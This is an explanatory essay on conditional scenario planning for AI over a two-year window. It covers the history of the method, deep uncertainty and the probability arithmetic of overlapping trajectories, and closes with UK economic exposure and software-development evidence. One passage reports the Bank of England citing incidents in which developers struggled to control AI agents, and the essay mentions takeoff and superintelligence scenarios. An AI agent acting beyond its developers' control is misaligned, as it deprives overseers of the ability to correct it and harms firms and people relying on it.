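# Planning for several AI trajectories at once: conditional scenarios over a two-year window

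## What is a conditional scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario planning means working through several accounts of how events might unfold, instead of relying on a single prediction. Analysts in the United States developed it during the Cold War, the oil company Shell took it up in the early 1970s, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. Many of the people who could use it for AI must make choices in late 2026 or 2027 that they will live with until at least late 2028. They include ministries setting training budgets, hospitals about to sign software contracts and families weighing up a degree. Experts disagree widely about what AI will do in that time.

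A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated trends or assumptions continue. A conditional scenario describes what would follow if stated conditions came about, without claiming that they will. The same subject can take any of these forms. Suppose that AI agents, which are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, take over most routine customer service, such as refunds, address changes and lost passwords. With invented figures, the three versions might read like this.

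| Form | The customer-service case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | By the end of 2028, AI agents will handle more than half of routine customer-service contacts in Britain (probability 60%). | A count at the end of 2028, and the forecaster's record over many such claims |
| Projection | Agents handle 20% of routine contacts today, and their share grows by 10 percentage points every six months. If that goes on for two years, the share reaches 60%. | A wrong starting figure or a slip in the arithmetic |
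| Conditional scenario | If agents take over most routine contacts, employers stop replacing clerks who leave, the remaining staff get the angry and complicated calls, and towns with large call centres lose entry-level jobs first. | Agents take over, and these things do not follow |

In practice, one form can turn into another. For example, if an analyst extends a past trend and a newspaper reports the endpoint as what "will" happen, the projection has become a forecast, even though no one has argued that the trend will last.

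A weakness of conditional scenarios is that nobody can check the predicted consequences if the condition never occurs. An author can partly get around this by looking at places where the condition already holds, such as firms that have handed their routine calls to software.

Readers can't tell from the word "scenario" alone which form they are reading. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, noted considerable confusion over the term's definition, which scholars in the field admit.

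### "A will happen", "B is likely given A" and "if A, plan for B"

Let A be the takeover of routine customer service by agents, and let B be mass redundancies at a call centre that is the largest private employer in its town. "A will happen" is a forecast about A alone. "B is likely given A" is a claim about the link between the two, and a person can hold it while thinking A far-fetched. The probabilities combine by multiplication:

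P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A has a chance of 20%, and B has a chance of 80% once A has happened, the chance of both is 16%. A reader of a vivid story about the redundancies may well come away with the 80%. (The total chance of redundancies may exceed 16%, since the owner could move the call centre abroad for reasons unrelated to AI.)

"If A, plan for B" is advice, and it depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose B is a round of redundancies, and the town council can negotiate a retraining agreement with a local college for £50,000 that would save £2 million if the redundancies came. Once A has happened, the agreement is worth its price if the chance of B is above 2.5%, so the council can sensibly plan for something it considers unlikely. Conversely, B may be nearly certain given A, but a plan is pointless if nothing the council can afford would reduce the harm.

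The probability of A does matter if the council has to act before it knows whether A is happening, as it must if the agreement takes a year to negotiate and the redundancies would follow A within months. With P(B given A) at 80%, the £50,000 is well spent if the chance of A is above roughly 3%, so councillors who put A at 10% and councillors who put it at 50% can vote for the same agreement. At a price of £1 million, the threshold rises to 62.5%, and the decision depends much more on how likely councillors think A is. This is one reason people disagree about whether scenarios should carry probabilities.

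### What a condition can be about

Some conditions concern things outside the planner's control, such as, for the town council, whether a large AI developer halves its prices. Others concern whether a measured trend continues, slows or speeds up. The scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) start from trend conditions, in which progress in AI capability has slowed, continued or accelerated sharply by 2030.

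A trend condition needs a measure, or two planners can both accept "progress continues" and mean different things by it. One possible measure is the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of about 12 hours for February 2026 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Office also cautions that this figure covers software engineering and does not imply the same autonomy in other work.

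A condition can also be about the planner's own policy, such as the council freezing hiring at its own switchboard. Estimating the probability of such a condition is of little use, because the planner decides whether it happens. Scenarios meant for testing policies therefore leave those policies out. The Government Office for Science left out any intervention by the UK government for this reason. Its warning that AI could do serious harm without government intervention is thus a conditional statement, and a reader who ignores the condition will mistake it for a forecast of harm.

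Whether a condition counts as policy or as part of the world depends on who is planning. A treaty on AI between the United States and China is a policy choice for those two governments, but it is part of the world for the Danish government or a call-centre worker in Leeds, who have little control over whether it is signed.

### Kahn, Wack and the oil price

Planners borrowed the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it means a short sketch of plot and characters. Like most accounts of the method, SRI's *Scenario planning* traces it to Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked closely with the US military. In RAND's crisis exercises, players received a sketch of a difficult but plausible situation and had to respond to it.

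*The use of scenarios*, an early text from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, not as a predictive device. Critics had complained that scenarios could stray far enough from reality to mislead. The text replies that nobody yet knows what that reality will be, so the complaint can apply only to a particular scenario, not to the method. That reply alone would excuse almost any story, but the text also says that a plausible scenario should begin from a reasonable version of the present, and that the people in it should behave as analysts or policymakers believe decision-makers behave.

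Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell, found that plausible stories were not enough to guide planning. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes his first attempt, at Shell's French company. He built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether France would liberalise its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce. They helped very little, because each pointed to an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. Wack later called such sets "first-generation" scenarios.

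It was more useful to ask which parts of the future were already settled. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, flooding will almost certainly follow at Rishikesh within two days and in the cities downstream in the days after that. Shell's planners came to see the oil market the same way. Demand for Middle Eastern oil was climbing fast, while countries with very large reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, could not usefully spend much more income and so had little reason to pump more. A steep price rise was coming, but its timing, its size and how governments would react remained uncertain.

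One family of the 1972 scenarios did get the timing wrong. It put the disruption in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement, but the disruption came in the autumn of 1973. To account for uncertainty about dates, Wack's team had by then included two "phantom" scenarios in the 1973 set, in which the break came five or fifteen years late, so that Shell could measure how much it would regret having prepared too early. Wack was describing his own work, but he acknowledged that its influence was limited, estimating that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

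Scenario planners still make forecasts, but they try to limit them to what events have already fixed, and to be open about the rest. A predetermined element is itself a forecast, though it may lack a date. According to a later history in Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. But by Wack's own account, he considered the 1972 scenarios of disruption more likely than the alternatives, and by 1973 he regarded the price rise as certain.

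In AI, money already spent is a reasonable candidate for a predetermined element. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The data centres built with this money will still be there in 2028, but whether customers will pay enough to justify them is a true uncertainty. Planners can confuse the two, and Wack thought that errors in studies of the future came more often from poor observation than from poor reasoning.

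### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

A widely cited typology sorts scenarios by what their user needs to know. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, distinguished three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how someone can reach a specific target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these to predictive, explorative and normative thinking. Each category has two types, which FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists:

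- Predictive scenarios are either forecasts or "what-if" scenarios, which trace the consequences of a specified event.
- Explorative scenarios are either external, varying what the planner cannot control, or strategic, varying what the planner does.
- Normative scenarios reach their target either by preserving present structures or by transforming them.

The first category uses the word "scenario" loosely. Börjeson and colleagues included predictive work because many practitioners call it scenario work, but they conceded that Kahn and his co-author Wiener would have rejected that usage. Conditional scenarios, as defined above, include the what-if and explorative types but not forecasts.

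Three well-known documents containing AI scenarios fall into different categories. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, while the Government Office for Science explored possibilities and gave no likelihoods. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by a group that includes most of the *AI 2027* team, is normative. In its story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

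In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends an agreement that it does not expect to happen, so it is not forecasting A. It does predict the effects that would follow the agreement, which is a claim about B given A. It also calls for bringing A about, whereas a contingency planner would only prepare for it. The group justifies the story form by what it calls scenario scrutiny, which tests a policy by trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds. It thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test. The test is useful but lenient when the people who favour a plan also write the story, and the group invites readers to judge *Plan A* against four rival plans.

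A normative scenario can be criticized for how it reaches its condition. Commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader, Tóth Csaba, argued that the plot of *Plan A* assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it leaves out a likely alternative, a government takeover of the AI companies. If this objection is right, the plan would be a poor guide to what anyone should do, even if everything it predicts after the agreement is correct.

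### Deep uncertainty

The standard way to decide under uncertainty is to predict first and act afterwards. The planner lists the possible states of the world, gives each one a probability, values the result of each available action in each state, and picks the action with the best average:

expected value of an action = sum over all states of (probability of the state × value of the action in that state)

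In the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) accept that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions fail under deep uncertainty, which the study defines as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. The phrase came from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had used it when discussing climate policy. In the most severe cases, people cannot even agree on the list of possible outcomes, so they have nothing to assign probabilities to.

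Averaging fails here for practical reasons as well as logical ones. Lempert and colleagues point out that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and that an action that is best under one set of assumptions may do badly under another. In a dispute with many parties, each will also tend to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. Scenarios avoid this problem because people who would never agree on the odds of a future can often agree that it is possible, and then discuss what they would do in it.

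Whether a two-year decision involves deep uncertainty is less obvious. Lempert and colleagues were writing about decades, and they accept that weighting by probability makes sense for many short-term problems, where there is a solid basis for estimating the odds. Some two-year questions about AI are like this. For example, an employer with good records can estimate how many call-centre staff will resign by late 2028. But their definition of deep uncertainty depends on ignorance and disagreement and sets no minimum time span, and people already disagree widely about the course of AI over the next few years. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. The Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030 range from AI that outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

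The Government Office for Science holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data. That is too strong for a two-year window, because events during that time will settle some of the open questions.

Lempert and colleagues name two drawbacks of scenarios. The first is that any small set of stories about a complex future is arbitrary and will miss futures that matter. The choice may also be predictably biased, because people prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories in which small changes add up, so the set may leave out a slow loss of entry-level jobs. The second drawback is that scenario planning, as usually practised, offers no systematic way to compare policies. A council that has seen its retraining agreement do well in one story and badly in two others still does not know whether to sign it.

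## What does it mean to say that AI trajectories are not exclusive?

A council considering three accounts of AI's future has to guess which one will come true only if they rule each other out. Many such accounts don't, and their authors often call them "not mutually exclusive", a phrase that can mean at least four different things.

### Exclusive and exhaustive

Statements about the future are exclusive if at most one of them can be true, and exhaustive if at least one of them must be true. A set can have either property without the other, as these pairs of statements about 2028 show.

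| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Exclusive and exhaustive | Spending on AI data centres is higher than in 2026; it is the same or lower |
| Exclusive, not exhaustive | Spending is more than double its 2026 level; it is less than half |
| Exhaustive, not exclusive | Spending is at least half its 2026 level; it is at most double |
| Neither | Spending is less than half its 2026 level; AI agents answer most customer-service calls |

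Two AI trajectories are exclusive only if they cannot both happen. Fast technical progress and an investment crash are not exclusive, because they could happen at the same time, even if that seems unlikely. Whether two predictions are exclusive also depends on their exact wording, including the dates. "Spending falls in 2027" and "spending is higher in 2028 than in 2026" can both be true, because spending could more than recover in 2028.

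The probabilities of exclusive statements add up to the chance that one of them comes true, so the total can't exceed 1. If the statements are also exhaustive, the total is exactly 1. Neither rule holds for statements that overlap, because their probabilities can total more than 1.

### Four meanings of "not exclusive"

The plainest meaning is that two trajectories can both hold fully in the same period. AI models might improve quickly during 2027 while investors, disappointed by revenues, cut their funding. A hospital would then have better software to choose from, but its suppliers might go bankrupt.

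"Not exclusive" can also mean that the future will mix elements of several stories, so no story has to be true as a whole. The future might have the technology of one, the job losses of another and the diplomacy of a third.

Sometimes the phrase means that one trajectory can turn into another. Two years of fast gains could end in a stall, and a stall could end in a breakthrough. Only one trajectory is under way at any moment, but a plan for the whole period has to deal with both.

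Finally, different places can be on different trajectories. A law firm may hand most of its document review to AI agents while the court across the street still works on paper.

These meanings call for different preparations. If two trajectories may hold together, the hospital has to ask whether it could cope with both at once. If the future will be a mixture, it is risky to adopt every part of one scenario. If one trajectory may turn into another, the hospital needs to know which of its decisions it could reverse. A health service with hospitals in different situations may need more than one plan.

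### The UK scenarios

The Government Office for Science describes its five scenarios for 2030 as not mutually exclusive. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six axes. The scale covers only outcomes the Office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond today's. A high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the best systems are affordable, while a high score for displacement means AI mainly replaces workers.

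| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five stories are exclusive as complete descriptions of 2030, meaning that no two of them can both be true. Most pairs are incompatible because their capability scores differ. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share a score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the stories in each pair differ on all five other axes. For example, British unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth but reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy.

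The Office describes its scenarios as not exclusive in the sense that the real future will include elements from each and could move from one into others. Both claims are reasonable, though it would be wrong to say that several scenarios could come true in full.

Scoring on six axes with five levels each allows 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles. Many of these would make no sense, but the stories cover only five. The real 2030 will probably match none of the five exactly and resemble different stories on different axes.

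Each story's outlook to 2040 describes how another trajectory could succeed it. After Augmented Growth, the legal and social habits that kept people in charge of most tasks may weaken and unemployment may rise, bringing the country closer to Transformation Economy. After Transformation Economy, full automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems far better than human experts, as in Take-Off. Even Slow Burn might end in a breakthrough that institutions are not prepared for. Succession also matters before 2030, because progress slows only after 2028 in both slow stories. A planner whose window closes in late 2028 could see progress continue throughout and still be heading for Slow Burn.

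The Office also expects adoption to vary between countries, sectors and firms, though it doesn't use this to explain why its scenarios aren't exclusive.

A single trajectory can appear in more than one story. The Office includes a fall in the AI market in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Open Frontier, the market falls because businesses switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and run, and the leading developers lose value. None of the five stories combines a market fall with rapid progress, but the Office doesn't claim that the two can't occur together. It says that a downturn may affect the pace of development but would not reduce AI's potential to transform the economy.

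### How the appliedAI Institute gets an exclusive set

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German study for European decision-makers, makes the opposite claim about its own set. It describes three courses that AI capability might take over 36 months, which it names Plateau, Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace, and it calls them mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. (It calls them "projections", but they are not calculations from a trend.)

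The claim is defensible because the three differ only in the speed of capability progress. Progress averaged over the same 36 months can't be both marginal and rapid. The appliedAI Institute treats policy, adoption and society's reactions as consequences, so they can't create extra combinations. The set therefore describes much less than the British one, and the institute states that it is not offering full scenarios.

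The three scenarios are exhaustive because the rule is only that one of them will "most closely describe" what happens. The closest scenario may still be a poor description. For example, if capability advanced rapidly for 18 months and governments then halted the training of new models, the rule would put this future under one of the three headings, perhaps Continued Pace, although the pace was never close to steady.

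Plateau is an especially broad heading. The institute says that a serious AI accident or a regulatory halt would make Plateau more likely, so the heading covers both a world in which researchers run out of ideas and one in which governments stop them after a disaster. A ministry would want to prepare for these differently.

The three courses are separate, but some of their effects overlap. The institute expects at least the effects it lists for Plateau in every case, including that companies hire fewer junior staff because AI handles routine analysis. A school-leaver looking for an office job therefore faces some of the same difficulty whichever course AI takes.

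### Three trajectories whose probabilities add up to 1.2

Trajectories that differ in kind, and not just in speed, can usually overlap. Suppose a planner gives a probability to each of three such trajectories for the period to late 2028. The figures are invented.

- Fast capability gains: 0.5
- A sharp fall in AI investment, or correction: 0.3
- Serious AI incidents followed by government restrictions: 0.4

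The total is 1.2. This would be an error if the three were exclusive. Here it is simply the average number of trajectories that will occur, and it shows that the planner must think some overlap possible. (A total below 1 would not have shown the reverse, because unlikely events can overlap too.)

To find out how much overlap to expect, the planner needs to know how the trajectories are related. The easiest assumption is that they are independent, meaning that news about one would not change the chances of the others. Then the probabilities multiply:

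P(none) = 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21

P(exactly one) = (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.44

P(two or more) = 1 − 0.21 − 0.44 = 0.35

On this assumption, the planner has about one chance in three of facing at least two of these trajectories in the window.

If the planner drops the assumption of independence, the chance that two or more trajectories occur can be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. The lower limit comes from counting occurrences across 100 equally likely futures. Fast gains occur in 50 of them, a correction in 30 and restrictions in 40, which makes 120 occurrences. Overlap is lowest when each future gets one occurrence first, which leaves 20 to add to futures that already have one. Each future has room for at most two more, so at least 10 futures must overlap.

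The planner gets the most overlap by pairing every occurrence with another, and 120 occurrences make at most 60 pairs. Both limits can be reached, as the table shows.

| What occurs | Independent | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.21 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fast gains only | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Correction only | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Restrictions only | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 |
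| Fast gains and correction | 0.09 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fast gains and restrictions | 0.14 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Correction and restrictions | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Two or more** | **0.35** | **0.10** | **0.60** |

In every column, fast gains have a total probability of 0.5, a correction 0.3 and restrictions 0.4. Three experts could agree on all these figures and still disagree by a factor of six about the chance of facing several trajectories at once, because even careful estimates of each trajectory's probability give little information about overlap.

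For two events, the joint probability can't be higher than the smaller of the two probabilities or lower than their sum minus 1. The exercise *Lower and Upper Bounds of the Probability of the Intersection* uses probabilities of 2/5 and 5/6, which add up to more than 1, so the two events must occur together with a probability of at least 7/30. No two of the planner's trajectories have probabilities that add up to more than 1, so any one pair could be exclusive. But the probabilities of all three add up to more than 1, so at least two of the trajectories must overlap.

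An obvious next step is to estimate the pairs as well. What such partial information implies about how many events will occur is a question that goes back to George Boole in the nineteenth century, according to Adler (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*. Pairs help, but they don't settle the matter. Suppose the planner is sure that each pair of trajectories is independent, so that fast gains and a correction occur together with probability 0.15, fast gains and restrictions with 0.20, and a correction and restrictions with 0.12. These add up to 0.47. A future with all three trajectories contains three pairs, so the sum counts it three times when it should count once:

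P(two or more) = 0.47 − 2 × P(all three)

The probability of all three could be anywhere from 0 to 0.12, so the probability of two or more lies between 0.23 and 0.47, which is still a wide range. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence (2020)* addresses the general version of this problem and describes finding exact limits on "at least k events" as challenging. In practice, the planner will learn more by asking why two trajectories might occur together.

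### Trajectories that reinforce or damp each other

Trajectory A reinforces trajectory B if it makes B more likely, so that P(B given A) is greater than P(B), and damps B if it makes B less likely. The Government Office for Science's glossary advises that the uncertainties behind a scenario set should be independent of each other. However, an annex to the same document lists ways in which its six uncertainties influence one another, which is closer to the truth about AI.

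Fast capability gains probably make serious incidents more likely. The Office expects safety measures and governance to lag behind capability, and to lag more when capability improves faster. A correction could also make incidents more likely, because investment cutbacks hold back safety research in both of the Office's slow scenarios.

Other links work in the opposite direction. Restrictions on training new models would slow capability gains. So would a loss of funding, because the largest training runs will probably cost over a billion dollars each by 2027, according to the Office's figures. Two trajectories can also share a cause. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, so a conflict there could both slow technical progress and frighten investors. Corrections would then be more common in futures without fast gains, even if neither had caused the other.

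Steady AI progress can become fast progress when advances in one area of AI research speed up others. According to the appliedAI Institute, AI that writes software speeds up the development of agents, and better agents take over more of the research. The institute doesn't claim to know whether these effects will build on each other enough to produce its Accelerated Pace trajectory, but it treats automated research as the main factor separating that trajectory from Continued Pace.

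For some pairs, even the direction of influence is unclear. The Office suggests that poor security could push countries to cooperate, as it does in Augmented Growth, where dangerous incidents lead allies to agree on safety standards. But it also thinks a lack of cooperation makes security worse. A country that sees its rivals cutting corners might seek cooperation or cut corners itself.

Whether two trajectories exclude each other can also depend on the length of the period. Suppose fast gains lead to an accident in early 2028, which leads to restrictions that slow progress. Over the whole two years, fast gains and restrictions go together, because the first caused the second, but in any single month they may exclude each other. Anyone estimating the link between them therefore has to specify the period.

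Links between trajectories can change what a planner should prepare for without much changing the total amount of overlap. Suppose restrictions have a probability of 0.6 with fast gains and 0.2 without, while a correction has a probability of 0.1 with fast gains and 0.5 without. The overall probabilities are still 0.4 for restrictions and 0.3 for a correction. If there is no further link between corrections and restrictions, the chance of two or more trajectories is 0.37, close to the 0.35 under independence. But the chance that fast gains and restrictions both occur rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the chance that fast gains and a correction both occur falls from 0.15 to 0.05. A hospital that had been preparing for the suppliers of better software to go bankrupt should now prepare more for sudden restrictions on using that software.

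### When none of the listed trajectories occurs

The planner's three trajectories are not exhaustive, so there is a chance that none of them happens. If they are independent, that chance is 0.21. Otherwise it depends on how much they overlap, because more overlap leaves more futures in which none of them occurs. Boole showed that the chance of at least one event occurring is no lower than the largest of the separate probabilities and no higher than their sum, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* recounts that Maurice Fréchet later proved these limits are the tightest possible using the separate probabilities alone. In the example, the chance that at least one trajectory occurs is between 0.5 and 1, so the chance of none is between 0 and 0.5.

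Things can still change under "none". Capability might improve at a moderate pace while investors keep paying and accidents stay too small to provoke governments. The appliedAI Institute argues that even if capability hardly improved, existing systems could transform much office work as organisations learn to use them. A training budget that assumed no change would therefore fail under "none" too.

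"None" also includes futures that nobody thought of, or that someone thought of and left out. The Government Office for Science accepts that high capability could exist alongside low adoption if legal, cultural or organisational barriers remain, but none of its five scenarios describes this. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption. Testing a policy against all five would therefore not show how it performs when highly capable AI is little used.

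A planner can make any list exhaustive by adding "none of the above". The probabilities then add up properly, but the added category is no use for planning until someone writes down what it might contain.

### Are overlapping categories sloppy?

A statistician might object to overlapping categories because, if a future fits more than one, people will count some harms twice and argue about where a case belongs. The usual formula for expected value also requires states of the world that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive.

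Mutually exclusive outcomes are easy to construct when a calculation needs them. Each of the three trajectories either occurs or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, listed in the first eight rows of the table above, and exactly one of them will occur.

Many calculations don't need the split. Suppose fast gains would cost a retraining fund an extra £10 million, a correction £20 million and restrictions £5 million, and that these costs simply add up when trajectories coincide. The expected extra cost is:

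(0.5 × £10m) + (0.3 × £20m) + (0.4 × £5m) = £13m

This is correct however the trajectories are linked, because the fund bears both costs if two trajectories occur. The fund needs the probabilities of the eight combinations when trajectories do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. Suppose fast gains and a correction together would cost £50 million instead of £30 million, say because workers replaced by software could not find jobs in a slump. The expected cost then rises by £20 million times the chance that both occur. From the separate probabilities alone, the fund can tell only that this chance is between 0 and 0.3, so the expected cost is between £13 million and £19 million.

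Always working with the combinations would be hard. Three trajectories need three probability estimates, but their eight combinations need seven (the last follows from the others), and ten trajectories have 1,024 combinations. Most people couldn't give a sensible probability for a correction with restrictions but without fast gains, let alone write a useful story about each of a thousand cases. The combinations also leave out the order of events. If order matters, the eight become sixteen, because two trajectories can arrive in two orders and three in six.

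The charge of sloppiness is fairer when it concerns vague definitions. Sorting futures into eight combinations requires deciding how large a fall in investment counts as a correction and how serious an incident must be to count. Exclusive categories need clear thresholds just as much. The appliedAI Institute separates its three courses by terms such as "marginally", "roughly at the pace observed in recent years" and "rapidly", so two careful readers could agree on everything that happened over the 36 months and still disagree about which course it followed.

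## How can one country, sector or household face several trajectories at once?

Two planners can agree on when a fall in AI investment counts as a correction and still have very different amounts to lose from one. An engineer with most of her savings in AI shares could lose the deposit for a house, while a plumber with his savings in a bank account might hardly notice. Exposure means how strongly a trajectory would affect a country, sector or household if it came about. Almost everyone is somewhat exposed to several trajectories, and because these move at different speeds, one often starts before another has finished.

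### Speed and exposure

AI capability has recently moved faster than most other things. METR's task horizon rose 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024, according to the Government Office for Science, to 12 hours in February 2026. Businesses change more slowly. The share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). Investors can change their minds within days, and a cyber attack can happen overnight, but governments often take years to pass a law and bring it into force. A company in 2027 could therefore be learning to use 2025 tools under 2020 rules while its investors worry about 2029.

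What all this does to one company or family depends on its exposures. Roughly:

total effect = sum over all trajectories of (exposure to the trajectory × how far the trajectory goes) + joint effects

An exposure can bring a gain or a loss. A price war between AI developers hurts their shareholders and helps their customer firms, so someone who owns shares in both the developers and those firms might neither gain nor lose overall.

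Joint effects appear when one trajectory changes the exposure to another. Suppose an insurer's clerks process claims with some help from an AI supplier. If the supplier's systems go down for a week, the clerks work more slowly. Two years later, AI agents process the claims and most of the clerks have left, so the same outage stops all payments. The insurer's exposure to incidents has grown, even if incidents are no more common. A planner's 2026 estimate of that exposure may be badly out of date by 2028.

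### The United Kingdom

In late 2026, Britain had wide but shallow adoption, nervous investors and a growing cyber threat, all at the same time.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), published on 29 October, provides the latest official figures on adoption. ABC Money reports that 52% of larger firms use AI. Adoption is 61% among firms in information and communication and 39% in business services and administration. Half of adopters report higher productivity, though the gains are generally modest, and 67% lack skills or knowledge. Because 14% of businesses consider AI tools to be of high or critical importance to their operations, losing an AI supplier would, for now, inconvenience many British firms but stop few of them from operating.

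The British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, has published two projections of how AI adoption could affect the economy. In the higher one, AI raises productivity by 57% across 12% of work tasks by 2030, and GDP ends 2031 more than 10% higher than it would otherwise be. The moderate one assumes a 35% gain across 4% of tasks, which raises GDP by about 2%. Multiplying each productivity gain by its share of tasks gives only 6.8% and 1.4%, so the modelling must include some knock-on effects. The adoption assumptions come from research by Anthropic, which sells AI systems and has an interest in high figures. Even so, the projections differ mainly in how widely and how well firms use AI, which depends on managers and training as well as on new models.

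AI investment is already supporting the British economy while also putting it at risk. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in November that AI investment was helping the economy hold up better than expected, particularly in business services. He also warned of trouble if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late or public trust weakens. Major share indices had already fallen by around 4–6% over three months, with little effect on other markets so far, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, a Reuters report by Milliken and Seers in The Business Times. Borrowing adds to the danger. The companies building AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to the same report.

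The cyber threat has grown for different reasons. In the November assessment in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and recent incidents in which developers struggled to control agents. It considers cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability than before. The Government Office for Science, which worked on its scenarios with the government's AI Security Institute, thinks AI-enabled attacks could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. A slowdown in AI progress would therefore not remove this risk.

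In late October, 21% of firms with 10 or more employees told the Office for National Statistics that they worried about cyber attacks on their supply chains, up from 12% a year earlier. The share worried about AI's effect on supply chains rose from 5% to 12% in about a month. Both shares are the highest since the question was first asked in 2024, according to ABC Money's *ONS survey finds firms increasingly worried about cyber attacks, AI and energy* (2026). Only a quarter of the sampled businesses replied, and the statisticians advise caution, so the jump in worry about AI may partly be noise.

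Policy changes on a separate timetable. The autumn Budget included more than £700 million for AI, mainly for infrastructure and security. Shevaun Haviland, who leads the British Chambers of Commerce, also wants a national strategy for business adoption and a regulatory framework for safety and security. Bailey wants countries, including China, to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. Britain can regulate its own banks and employers fairly quickly, but it has much less influence over what American and Chinese developers build.

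Each trajectory would affect a country through different groups. A market fall would hit pension funds and lenders first, displacement would hit people looking for office jobs, and a cyber attack could hit any firm that shares a supplier with the victim. But these effects can overlap. The Bank of England argues that complex and opaque financing of AI makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another, and that shared technologies and providers further connect financial firms. Its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had already warned that several vulnerabilities could be triggered at the same time.

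Some of the pressure comes from outside AI. War in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices and interest rates, and governments with larger debts are less able to respond to the next shock. A fall in AI shares would therefore do more damage to Britain in 2027 than the same fall would when energy was cheap and public borrowing was low.

### Software development

Software developers took up generative AI early, and researchers can count much of what they produce. The evidence from this sector is better than from most others, and it supports several different conclusions.

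*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The company put no limit on the use of commercial AI coding tools. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the main estimates used the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other changes at the company.

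The average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of the rise came from changes that affected everyone, and He and colleagues' main estimate for AI use is smaller, at 1.46 times. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. In a basic comparison, the average effect of adoption is 42%. Two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

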